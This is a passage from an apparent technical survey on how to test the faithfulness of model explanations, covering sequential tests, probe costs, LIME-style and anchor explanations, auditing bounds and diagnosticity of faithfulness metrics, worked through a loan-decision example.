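If it declines more often, the average is below 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore reject the claim once the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim, however often they check. If the real refusal rate is 60%, reaching 20 takes roughly ten runs.

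The tester may also pause, continue later or switch to another probe, as long as they fix each bet before seeing the answer. Their wealth can therefore carry over from one probe to the next, which is useful when each result suggests the next edit. But they can't run a hundred probes and then count only the bets on those that failed.

Wealth that stays low is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. To accept the explanation, the tester needs another bet, for example against the claim that the refusal rate has fallen below 80%. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues compare two versions of a language model, they call the change in accuracy negligible only after rejecting both a rise and a fall larger than a chosen tolerance.

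### What a probe costs

The number of runs is a poor measure of cost when some runs cost far more than others. Building a probe is a one-off cost. Someone has to write the edit and check it, and a predictor has to work out what each rule implies. Each run then costs a call to the model and perhaps another call to classify its answer. A human check can be either kind of cost. A person may judge once what the explanation predicts for a probe, or read every answer the model gives. For each probe,

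cost = building + predictor calls + one-off human check + runs × (model call + reading the answer)

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses example prices of $0.01 for an automated score and $0.20 for a human review. At such prices, a weak probe can be better value than a strong one. Suppose one probe asks the model for a full decision letter that a person must read. It costs $0.21 per run, and F predicts "decline" 90% of the time while the rival predicts it 10% of the time. Another probe asks for a one-word decision and costs $0.01 per run. For this probe, F still predicts "decline" 90% of the time, but the rival predicts it 50% of the time.

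| | Letter | One word |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information from the first run | 0.53 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Information per dollar | 2.5 bits | 15 bits |
| Runs to reach 19 to 1 if F is true | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of those runs | $0.42 | $0.08 |

The cost of writing a probe can reverse this result. If the letter probe already exists and the one-word probe costs $0.50 to write, the letter probe costs $0.42 in total and the one-word probe costs $0.58. If the tester can use the same probes on two models, the totals are $0.84 and $0.66, so the one-word probe is cheaper again.

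Ranking probes one at a time by information per dollar can lead to a poor choice when several rivals remain. Suppose F is in the lead, R3 and R4 are still possible, and all runs cost the same. The tester scores each probe by its evidence against the rival it separates least well from F. The combined edit scores zero because it doesn't separate F from R4, and lowering the debt scores zero because it doesn't separate F from R3. A weak probe on which F predicts 90% and both rivals predict 80% scores 0.053 bits and ranks first. It needs about 80 runs, while alternating the two strong probes needs about four.

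Vershinin and colleagues prove that the best policy instead divides the average information from the whole mix of actions by the mix's average cost. In this example, lowering the debt should still get half of the runs even if it cost three times as much per run as the combined edit, because the only other probe that separates F from R4 is the feeble one, which does so far too slowly. The original Chernoff test ignores cost. In the monitoring problem of *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023), it always observes every process at once, so it stops early but has a high cost.

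Vershinin and colleagues also consider cancelling an action partway through if its cost proves high. For a language model, that would mean cutting off long answers. But their analysis assumes that an action's cost is unrelated to which hypothesis is true. If a model reasons for longer before approving a loan than before declining one, cutting off long answers would make the model look stricter than it is.

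### Choosing which probes to build

*Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (Das and Gupta, 2026) separates the decision about which probes to build from the decision about which to run, whereas most theories of testing assume that the experiments already exist. The task is to identify which language model, from a known list, is behind an anonymous chat window. An outer stage selects a set of probes to construct, and an inner stage runs them one at a time until one model is probable enough.

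To measure how well a probe separates two models, they sort the possible answers into categories and add up the differences in probability:

distance = sum, over categories, of |probability under one model − probability under the other|

If two models give "decline" probabilities of 90% and 10%, the distance between them is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The designer chooses a margin η and looks for the cheapest set of probes in which at least one probe separates each pair of models by η or more. Das and Gupta prove that this is exactly the weighted set cover problem, a standard computer science problem of covering every item on a list at the lowest total price.

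For explanations, the tester compares rules instead of models. To reach a verdict, the tester only has to distinguish F from each rival rule, not the rivals from one another. With 30 rivals, that means 30 pairs instead of 465. The loan example shows how the choice works, using invented prices.

| Edit | Price to build | Rivals it separates from F |
|---|---|---|
| Lower debt | $1 | R1, R2, R4 |
| No note | $1 | R2, R3 |
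| Higher income | $2 | R1 |
| Higher income, no note | $3 | R1, R2, R3 |

Lowering the debt and removing the note make up the cheapest set of edits that covers all four rivals, at $2. Replacing the note removal with the combined edit would double the price without speeding up a Chernoff test when F is true, since both sets give at least 1.27 bits per run against every rival.

Das and Gupta also limit the number of runs that the inner stage needs. With M candidates, a margin of η and a permitted error rate of δ, it is at most

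(M − 1) × (8 ÷ η²) × ln((M − 1) ÷ δ)

where the tester rounds the part after (M − 1) up to a whole number. The proof uses a knockout tournament. Two candidates meet on the probe that best separates them, the tester runs it a fixed number of times, and the one closer to the observed rate goes on to face the next candidate. For a verdict, the tester can compare F with each rival in turn and accept it only if it wins every comparison. The same bound then applies.

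With F and four rivals, a margin of 1.6 and a 5% error rate, the bound is 56 runs. If the best probes separate the rules only as 90% against 80%, the margin falls to 0.2 and the bound rises to 3,508. These are worst cases, and Das and Gupta note that the margin doesn't determine the number of runs actually needed. Still, the difference between the bounds shows why it can be worth putting more effort into building a probe that separates the rules better.

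Das and Gupta can send every probe to every model on their list and see how each one answers. A rule can't be queried this way, and unless it is written as code, a predictor model has to estimate its answers. Das and Gupta's method of estimating distances by sampling would need about 200,000 samples for five rules and 55 probes with two possible answers, given an uncertain zone of 0.5 around the margin and a 5% chance of failure. Asking a predictor directly for each probability takes 275 calls, but doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right. We can also be less sure than in their problem that the list includes the right candidate, because the model may follow a rule that nobody has written down.

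### What CHIVE costs

Karvonen and colleagues give one of the few detailed accounts of the cost of testing causes in practice. They ran a thorough version of CHIVE, their automated search, to produce evaluation data and a lighter version to produce training data.

| Per investigation | Evaluation data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | about 10–15 | about 5–8 |
| Answers per behaviour rate | 30 | 10 |
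| Readings by the judge model | 5 | 1 |
| Screening | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Investigation | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| Verification | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.9 | $0.9 |

The total cost was about $3,300 for 1,736 investigations and $26,000 for 28,330. The investigator model rereads its growing record at every step, so without a discount for text already processed, that stage would have cost about $2.60 per investigation instead of $0.96. Verification costs nearly as much as investigation in the thorough version because five judges each read the whole record. Karvonen and colleagues think one judge would probably be enough. A tester who already has an explanation to check also doesn't need the screening stage, so the comparable cost is about $1.10.

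The table covers only calls to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that screens, investigates and verifies. It omits the answers from the model under study, which the researchers generated on their own servers, and the calls to a smaller Claude model that classifies each answer. A thorough investigation needs 300 to 450 new answers of up to 500 tokens each. If the model under study cost as much per token as Opus, those answers alone would cost at most $3.75 for 300 or $5.60 for 450, two to three times the listed total. The table also omits the researchers' time. Getting the screening prompt to find interesting behaviours took more manual work than any other stage.

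Using Qwen3.5-397B instead of Opus as the investigator cuts the cost of successful investigations to less than a tenth. The measured rates are just as valid, because they come from the answers of the model under study, but a weaker investigator may try fewer or less interesting hypotheses.

### Using a cheap model to choose the runs

When a tester wants to estimate an explanation's average failure rate over thousands of cases, a model that takes little compute to run can help them choose which cases to test. Researchers call the general method active testing, and the model a surrogate. The tester runs more of the cases where the surrogate predicts that failure is likely, then weights the results so that these cases don't count too heavily in the average.

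Suppose a surrogate marks 100 of 1,000 loan applications as suspicious. The tester runs 50 suspicious applications and 50 others, chosen at random within each group. The explanation fails on 20 of the suspicious ones and 1 of the others. The raw failure rate is 21%, but the estimate for all 1,000 is

(100 × 20/50 + 900 × 1/50) ÷ 1,000 = 5.8%

If those rates are typical, this estimate has about a third less variance than one from 100 applications chosen entirely at random. A classic rule called Neyman allocation reduces the variance further by giving each group a share of the runs proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here, that means running 28 suspicious applications and 72 others, which makes the variance 44% lower than with random selection. The suspicious group gets far more than its 10% share but not most of the runs, because the other group is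 nine times as large.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used surrogates to estimate how well language models classify text. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. The median reduction in the estimate's error, compared with random sampling, was 32%. Reductions were typically 25% to 50% and sometimes reached 80%. Squared error usually falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction saves about a third of them. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model ten times its size, even when it was given none of the larger model's answers beforehand.

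Most of these experiments aimed to reduce the number of correct labels needed. When testing an explanation, it is usually more important to limit runs of the model. Berrada and colleagues also tried a version for that situation, where the labels are known and the aim is to run the large model less. It beat random sampling on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

Their method clearly failed in one case, on film reviews with many wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the large model's answer looked worst, 75% were mislabelled. Sampling the cases that look most likely to go wrong also picks up cases where the data are wrong. For probes, these data errors would be botched edits and mistaken predictions, so the cases that look most suspicious deserve the most careful human checks.

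The savings are smaller when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that Berrada and colleagues' weighting did no better than random sampling on written answers. A case that is easy for the surrogate but hard for the larger model is rarely sampled, but gets a huge weight when it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues instead group cases by how much the surrogate's own answers vary in meaning, and sample at random within each group. This saved between 15% and 28% of the labels on four benchmarks, with an average of 22.9%.

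Rare cases with huge weights are an even bigger problem when the tester wants to stop early. Zhou and colleagues show that Neyman allocation can then be much worse than uniform sampling. Under Neyman allocation, the tester seldom checks an outcome that a judge model is 99% sure of. A betting test has to keep every bet small in case the judge is wrong about such an outcome, so the evidence builds slowly even if the judge never is. In their simulations, Neyman allocation used more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time.

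Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to check each case with a probability at least proportional to how far the judge's prediction could be too high. They tested it on multiple-choice questions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as their method. Uniform sampling needed 5.4 times as many without the judge, but only 1.36 times as many when it used the judge's predictions to correct the estimate. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the predictions at all, so testers who want a simple method can sample uniformly and correct the estimate with the judge's predictions.

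The surrogate can't replace the checks. Ao and colleagues prove that when a judge's errors differ between the options it compares, even unlimited scores from it can't guarantee the right choice. Having people check only the cases where the judge seems unsure doesn't fix this unless the tester corrects for how those cases were selected. Ao and colleagues also reduce the cost of human work by using one person's correct label for a case to score the outputs of several systems. Similarly, a tester can reuse one human judgement of what an explanation predicts on a probe each time the probe is run.

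### Batches

A tester who sees each answer before choosing the next run can stop early and can change what they run next. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) analyses these two benefits separately, because a tester can have one without the other.

Calls often cost less when submitted in batches. Karvonen and colleagues paid half price for the stages they could batch, but full price for the investigation, because each step depends on the last. That discount can cancel the benefit of stopping early. Separating 90% from 80% takes a batch of 130 runs, which at half price cost as much as 65 ordinary runs, slightly less than the 70 or so that Wald's test needs. A compromise is to run small batches and update a betting test after each one.

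Testers should choose the probes in a batch together, because the highest-ranked ones may all distinguish between the same explanations. In the earlier example, where F has probability 1/2 and each of R1 to R4 has 1/8, the combined edit and the edit that lowers the debt tied at 0.30 bits. Running the combined edit twice gives 0.41 bits, while running each of the two edits once gives 0.54 bits.

### More probes or more runs

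With a fixed budget, the tester has to decide between running many probes a few times and running a few probes many times. For an average failure rate over many cases, the best number of runs per probe is

√[(variance between runs of one probe ÷ variance between probes) × (cost of building a probe ÷ cost of a run)]

Suppose the model contradicts the explanation in 90% of runs on a fifth of the applications, and in 10% of runs on the rest. The variance between runs is 0.09, and the variance between applications is 0.10. If building a probe costs ten times as much as running it, the formula gives three runs per probe. If it costs a hundred times as much, the formula gives about nine. If the probes come free from a table of real cases, one run each is best.

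A tester who wants to know what one particular edit does needs more runs. The standard error of the difference can be as high as 22 percentage points with 10 runs before the edit and 10 after, and up to 13 points with 30 runs each. CHIVE's threshold of 50 points for a real effect is nearly four times that 13-point error. Once the rate is reasonably clear, the money is better spent on testing a reworded version of the edit than on more runs of the same text.

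## Testing feature-weight and rule explanations

Some explanations come from a separate program, which runs the model on many changed versions of one input and summarises the answers in a formula. The formula may be a set of feature weights or an if-then rule, and it applies only to inputs similar to the original. Because formulas make exact predictions, researchers have worked out mathematically which changed inputs are worth running. But most of their methods choose inputs for building an explanation, and testing an existing one calls for different inputs.

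### Weights from random changes

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method from 2016, is one of the most popular ways to get feature weights. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, LIME changes the input at random many times, runs the model on each version, and finds the weights w that minimise

sum over changed inputs z of π(z) × [f(z) − w·z]²

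Here f(z) is the model's probability of a given answer, and w·z is the formula's prediction, the sum of each feature times its weight. The locality weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original input, so nearby inputs count for more.

For the loan, let each feature be 1 if the application keeps its original value (high debt, low income, "doubtful" note) and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model declines only when debt is high *and* the note is bad, and all eight combinations count equally. The best-fitting formula with a constant gives debt and the note weights of 0.5 each and income a weight of 0. A model that declines when debt is high *or* the note is bad gets the same weights. Only the constant differs, −0.25 for the first model and +0.25 for the second, and people who read feature weights seldom look at the constant.

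Random changes also make LIME unstable. Slack and colleagues show one defendant's record for which LIME gave contradictory weights with 100 changes and with 2,000. Their version, BayesLIME, adds a margin of error to each weight and estimates how many more runs will shrink it to a chosen size. For 95% confidence,

extra runs = 4s² ÷ [π̄ × (W ÷ 1.96)²] − S

where s² is the formula's average squared error so far, π̄ the average locality weight, W the margin wanted, and S the number of runs already done. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs in total. On pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimate for the loosest margin ranged from 200 extra runs to 5,000, depending on the picture.

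BayesLIME's margins accurately show how close LIME's weights are to those it would give after many more changes, but even those later weights can describe the model poorly. With 100 changes, between 91% and 97% of BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the weights that LIME gives after 10,000 changes. In the loan example, more runs would make the weights of 0.5 more certain without showing whether the model requires both causes or either one.

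### Choosing the changes

BayesLIME can also use *focused sampling* to reduce the number of runs. It starts with a small random set, generates a batch of candidate changes, and favours those whose answers the current formula predicts with the least certainty. On 100 pictures of French bulldogs, the explanations stabilised within a couple of hundred runs, while random changes took over 1,000. Slack and colleagues report an overall speed-up of at most a factor of two, perhaps because scoring the candidates also takes time.

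The least certain predictions tend to be for inputs far from the original, where a local formula matters least. UnRAvEL, which Saini and Prasad (2021) introduced in *Select Wisely and Explain*, corrects for this. It replaces the linear formula with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that comes with an estimate of its uncertainty at every point, and runs the input x with the highest value of

(uncertainty at x) − (distance from x to a random point near the original)

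As the runs accumulate, the random point and the chosen inputs move closer to the original, until they coincide with it. Saini and Prasad treat this as a sign that the method has converged. Those last runs would be wasted in testing an explanation, because every rival rule on the list already predicts the original answer.

### EAGLE's selection rule

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, derive the choice from expected information gain instead. Their method, EAGLE, keeps LIME's linear formula and assumes that the model's answers scatter around it with variance σ²/π(z), so that distant inputs are noisier evidence. The uncertainty about the weights is then a bell curve in several dimensions, whose spread is described by a matrix V. Running input z changes it to

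V_new⁻¹ = V⁻¹ + π(z) z zᵀ

The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of the determinant of V, written |V|, plus a constant. The information gained from the run is therefore ½ log₂(|V| ÷ |V_new|). A standard identity, the matrix determinant lemma, gives |V| ÷ |V_new| = 1 + π(z) zᵀVz, so

gain = ½ log₂(1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

The gain rises with π(z) zᵀVz, so EAGLE runs the candidate with the largest product. The factor zᵀVz measures the uncertainty in the formula's prediction for z, and π(z) gives less weight to more distant candidates.

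This example uses two features, debt and income, measured in steps away from the original application. The locality weight is 0.5 for a change of one step in one feature, 0.25 for one step in both, and 0.0625 for two steps in one. V starts as the identity matrix, so the uncertainty about each feature's weight is 1. Running a one-step change in debt cuts the uncertainty about debt's weight to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and leaves income's at 1. The next candidates then score as follows.

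| Change | π(z) | zᵀVz | Product | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, one step | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |
| Income, one step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 bits |
| Both, one step each | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 bits |
| Income, two steps | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 bits |

EAGLE changes income by one step. Focused sampling ignores the candidate's own distance and would favour the two-step change.

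V does not depend on the model's answers, so a surprising answer changes the estimated weights but not which input EAGLE runs next. This follows from assuming that the linear formula is right, and it makes EAGLE poorly suited to finding places where the formula is wrong.

Chugh and colleagues prove that the products for the first t runs add up to at most

2d ln(1 + t/d)

where d is the number of features and no change is longer than 1. With ten features, the limit is 48 after 100 runs and 92 after 1,000, so later runs add much less than early ones. But the proof doesn't use the selection rule, and the same limit holds for random changes. It is no evidence that EAGLE learns faster.

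They also bound the number of runs that bring the weights within a distance ν of the true ones with probability 1 − δ. It is on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (κν²)

where κ measures how well the runs cover the direction they cover least. Chugh and colleagues describe this as linear growth in the number of features. Under their own limit on the length of a change, however, κ can't exceed 1/d, so the bound grows at least with the square of d. It also requires the model to be truly linear near the input.

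### How much the choice of inputs helped

Chugh and colleagues compared EAGLE with eight other methods on four tabular and two image datasets, allowing 500 runs per explanation. They repeated the whole procedure and measured how much the lists of the five most important features overlapped, dividing the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. EAGLE averaged between 0.78 and 0.86 and scored highest on four of the six datasets. A method that fits small decision trees scored higher on criminal records (0.83 against 0.80), and one that samples only close to the original scored higher on ImageNet photographs (0.92 against 0.83).

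EAGLE needed 310 to 390 runs to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This is not surprising, because EAGLE is designed to reduce that uncertainty. On a separate measure of consistency between repetitions, EAGLE usually matched BayesLIME after 60 to 240 runs.

These scores depend heavily on the set-up. In Saini and Prasad's experiments on three classification datasets, UnRAvEL's lists overlapped by 0.71 to 0.85 and LIME's by only 0.17 to 0.48. In the EAGLE study, which Prasad co-wrote, LIME scored higher on tabular data, at 0.65 to 0.77 against UnRAvEL's 0.28 to 0.50. The first study tested explanations of support vector classifiers over 100 runs, and the second tested explanations of random forests over 500. A high stability score also doesn't show that explanations are faithful, since a program that named the same five features for every input would score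 a perfect 1.

Whether selecting probes is worthwhile depends on how long each model run takes and how much it costs. For 500 runs on the criminal records, LIME took 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2, BayesLIME 14.6 and UnRAvEL 102. In the time EAGLE takes, LIME could try tens of thousands of random changes on a model that answers this quickly. With a large language model, where one answer can take seconds and costs money, saving 100 runs would easily justify a few seconds of calculation.

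### If-then rules

Feature weights don't show how far from the original they apply. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a program that judges "This movie is not bad" to be positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight there, which would mislead anyone who applied it to a sentence containing "not good". Their alternative is a rule: if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the program will almost always judge it positive. They call such a rule an anchor, and define

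precision = the chance that a random changed input that meets the rule's conditions gets the original answer

coverage = the chance that a random changed input meets those conditions

An anchor must have a precision of at least τ, which is set at 95%. Among the rules that qualify, the preferred one is the rule with the most coverage.

Finding it takes many decisions about which candidate rule to try next. Ribeiro and colleagues treat these as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, a pull is one run on a random input that meets the rule's conditions, and the pull pays out if the model repeats its original answer. The simplest version works like this:

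1. Start with an empty rule and form candidates by adding one condition, such as "debt is above 40%".
2. Run the model once for the candidate with the best record so far and once for the competitor that could still turn out best.
3. Repeat until the leader's lower confidence limit is within 0.1 of that competitor's upper limit.
4. Keep sampling the winner until its lower limit rises above 95% or its upper limit falls below it. If it fails, add another condition and return to step 2.

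The full method keeps the ten best candidates at each stage rather than one, since a greedy choice can't be undone.

The limits come from the KL divergence. After n runs with an observed agreement of p, a precision q remains possible as long as

n × KL(p‖q) ≤ β

With a single rule and a single check at 95% confidence, β is log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. If the model gives the original answer every time, 59 runs are enough to accept the rule. At 98% agreement, it takes about 250. Rejecting a rule takes about six runs if it holds 60% of the time, but about 800 if it holds 93% of the time, because 93% is so close to the threshold. The real procedure needs more runs. In the software library documented by the company Seldon, β depends on the number of candidates and the number of sampling rounds so far.

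In a study with 26 students, people who had seen one anchor were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they chose to make, compared with 58% to 98% for people who had seen one LIME explanation. People with anchors also answered faster, but they made predictions on only 25% to 43% of cases, compared with 54% to 89% with LIME, so they mainly learned when not to guess. Multiplying accuracy by the share of cases predicted shows that people with LIME made more correct predictions in total on all four tasks.

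### When the explanation is given

A tester with a finished formula has no weights to estimate and only needs inputs on which the formula disagrees with a rival. If the rival is another set of weights that differs from the explanation's by Δ, then under EAGLE's assumptions about noise the evidence from one run is proportional to

π(z) × (z·Δ)²

Suppose the explanation gives the officer's note no weight but the tester suspects that the note matters. Then Δ is zero for every other feature, so only edits to the note are informative. With ten equally uncertain features, EAGLE would devote about a tenth of its effort to the note.

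The difference is larger when the rival isn't linear. In the example with debt and income, suppose the tester has already changed each by one step, separately. EAGLE's product is now 0.33 for repeating either change or for making both together, so it ranks the three options equally. But only the combined change can test whether the two effects simply add up.

Anchors need their own kind of test because they apply only to inputs that meet their conditions. The rule "If debt is above 40%, the model declines" is true both of a model that declines for high debt alone and of one that declines for high debt or a bad note. Lowering the debt can't refute the rule, so the tester has to keep the debt high and vary everything else.

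To check a stated precision, a tester can draw new inputs at random from those that meet the conditions. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, point out that after n draws the estimate is off by Δ or more with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2Δ²n)

Getting within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 runs, and getting within five takes 738. These have to be fresh runs, not the ones used to produce the rule.

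### Auditing from random cases

The tester in these examples can run the model on any input. Rejected applicants who pool their letters can't do that. They have only the decisions and explanations that the bank happened to send them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many cases such a group needs. In their framework, an explanation of the decision on x consists of a region R around x and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside that region. They define

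local loss = the chance that g(x′) ≠ f(x′) for a random case x′ inside R

local mass = the chance that a random case falls inside R

An explanation is bad if its local loss is at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. The auditor wants to know what share of all explanations are bad. The *locality* λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

The auditor can judge an explanation only from other cases in its region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of 100,000 letters will contain 0.1 such applicants on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations on which the method fails at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is roughly 1/λ or more. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't help with the models they construct, because a handful of cases per region gives no information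 about them.

They also prove that an auditor can succeed with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the permitted errors in γ and in the final share. The method splits the cases in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Both bounds grow at nearly the same rate as λ shrinks, so the size of the regions largely decides whether the audit is feasible.

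In one example of how small the regions can get, the data lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. An explanation consists of a ball around a point and a flat boundary inside it. For a point on the outer sphere, a large ball takes in so much curvature that no flat boundary fits. With d features, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d), which for 20 features is about one case in 1.2 billion.

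Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Conditional Averages*, where they study how to use random cases to estimate the average answer in each input's neighbourhood. Their results apply directly to auditing anchors. The number of cases needed depends on how many inputs can all lie outside each other's neighbourhoods, so it is large when there are many small, separate regions.

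### What chosen inputs can avoid

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that more access to the model might overcome the limit, but they don't analyse that case. Much of the difficulty disappears for a tester who can write inputs. The 1/λ comes from waiting for a case to land in the region, and this tester can write one there instead. Estimating one explanation's local loss to within ten percentage points takes 185 runs, whether the region holds a tenth of all applicants or a billionth. Checking 100 explanations would take 18,500 runs.

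Local loss is an average over the cases that really occur inside the region, so to draw random cases the tester has to know how common each kind is. Finding real cases brings back the 1/λ factor, and inventing cases changes what the average measures, even if every invented case is possible. Bressan and colleagues show that for some neighbourhoods, nobody can learn the averages from random cases even when they know the model completely, because they don't know how often each input occurs. The simplest solution is to fix a set of edits in advance and report the failure rate on that set, without calling it the rate among real applicants.

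Choosing inputs doesn't make a rare failure easy to find either. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) studies policies, the rules by which an agent picks its actions. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* considers M candidates that differ only in a few places, so that each query can expose at most about b of them. An auditor who wants to succeed with probability 1 − δ then needs at least

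((1 − δ)M − 1) ÷ b

queries. With 1,000 candidates, one exposed per query and a 5% chance of failure, that is 949. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a related bound for fairness audits. If the possible models are varied enough, even an auditor who picks every query may need a number that grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the audit permits. Neither result is about explanations, but the same problem arises if a model departs from its explanation in one of 1,000 kinds of case and nothing suggests which.

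Any report of the result should include the region's size, because a region that contains only the original input has a local loss of zero but gives people no new information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly points out that tautologies are perfectly faithful but useless.

### Explanations that save queries

Explanations can also make the model itself easier to audit. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing only one feature, such as an applicant's sex, ever changes a model's answer. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of all such pairs get different answers, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

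One query can be enough to show whether a linear model uses a feature, if the explanation for each decision is the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. A flat boundary separates the model's approvals from its refusals, and the shortest path to that boundary is perpendicular to it. The difference between the two inputs is therefore proportional to the model's weights. If the applicant's sex is the same in both inputs, the weight on sex is zero.

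Anchors can be much less helpful. In the worst case, the region they describe gives the auditor no more information than the answer itself, and the auditor needs about as many queries as it would to learn the whole model without explanations. Typical anchors help more, cutting the number of queries by more than half on census data. For decision trees, where the explanation is the path that led to the decision, the savings varied. The auditor needed 54 queries on average instead of 905 for random pairs on a tree that predicts credit defaults, and two instead of nine on one that classifies land cover.

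These explanations save runs only if they are true. An auditor who doubts them has to check them first, which can take more runs than the explanations save. Verifying an anchor's precision to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 runs by the formula above, while 300 random pairs would find a 1% effect without any explanation. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who expect false anchors to ignore them and test the pairs directly. A nearest opposite case is partly easier to check. One run shows whether it gets the opposite answer, but showing that no closer case does may require searching the whole space in between.

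## Checking that the probes can tell good explanations from bad

When an explanation passes every probe, either it is faithful or the probes were too weak to expose it. The result alone can't show which. Testers can find out by first running the probes on models whose decision rules they already know. They pair a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same answer, score both, and count how often the faithful one wins. Researchers call this share the test's diagnosticity:

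diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores strictly higher) ÷ (all pairs)

A test that always prefers the faithful explanation has a diagnosticity of 1. One that gives out random scores, with no ties, averages 0.5.

Five loan models that always follow their rules illustrate how to check a set of probes. One declines for high debt, one for low income, one for a "doubtful" note, one only for high debt and the note together, and one for either high debt or the note. Each model's own rule is its faithful explanation and the other four rules are unfaithful, which makes 20 pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful explanation. An explanation scores a point for each probe where it predicts the model's answer.

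Raising the debt has a diagnosticity of 0 because every pair ties. Lowering the debt scores 0.6. Lowering the debt in one probe and removing the note in another scores 0.9, with ties only between the low-income rule and the rule that needs either cause. Two probes picked at random from the eight changed applications score 0.66 on average.

### Same answer, different reasons

We don't know in advance what rule a real language model follows, so we have to give it one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing the facts a model relies on. In one example, the question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. If a model has learned that Khan had sixteen children and Caesar three, it should answer yes. A copy edited to put Khan's number at seven should also answer yes. An explanation that cites sixteen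 children is then faithful to the original model but not to the copy.

This kind of multi-step reasoning question was one of four tasks. In fact-checking, an edit might make the model treat the baseball player Satchel Paige as a hurling player, and the model then has to say whether he plays baseball. In object counting, the edits change which category an object belongs to. In the analogy task, they change a country's capital, so the old capital is now related to the country only as a city in it.

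The main experiments used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Zaman and Srivastava made each edit by putting the new fact in the prompt and telling the model to use it. They also supplied the explanations instead of asking the models for them, and then compared seven tests:

- Counterfactual edits is the word-insertion test, which fails an explanation that leaves out an inserted word that changed the answer.
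- Simulatability checks whether a small Llama model can predict the answer from the explanation.
- Early answering cuts off a third of the model's step-by-step reasoning, filler tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, and adding mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer alone.
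- CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
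| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
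| CC-SHAP, step-by-step reasoning | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of its eight measurements, but never above 0.609. No test scored significantly above 0.5 on the multi-step questions.

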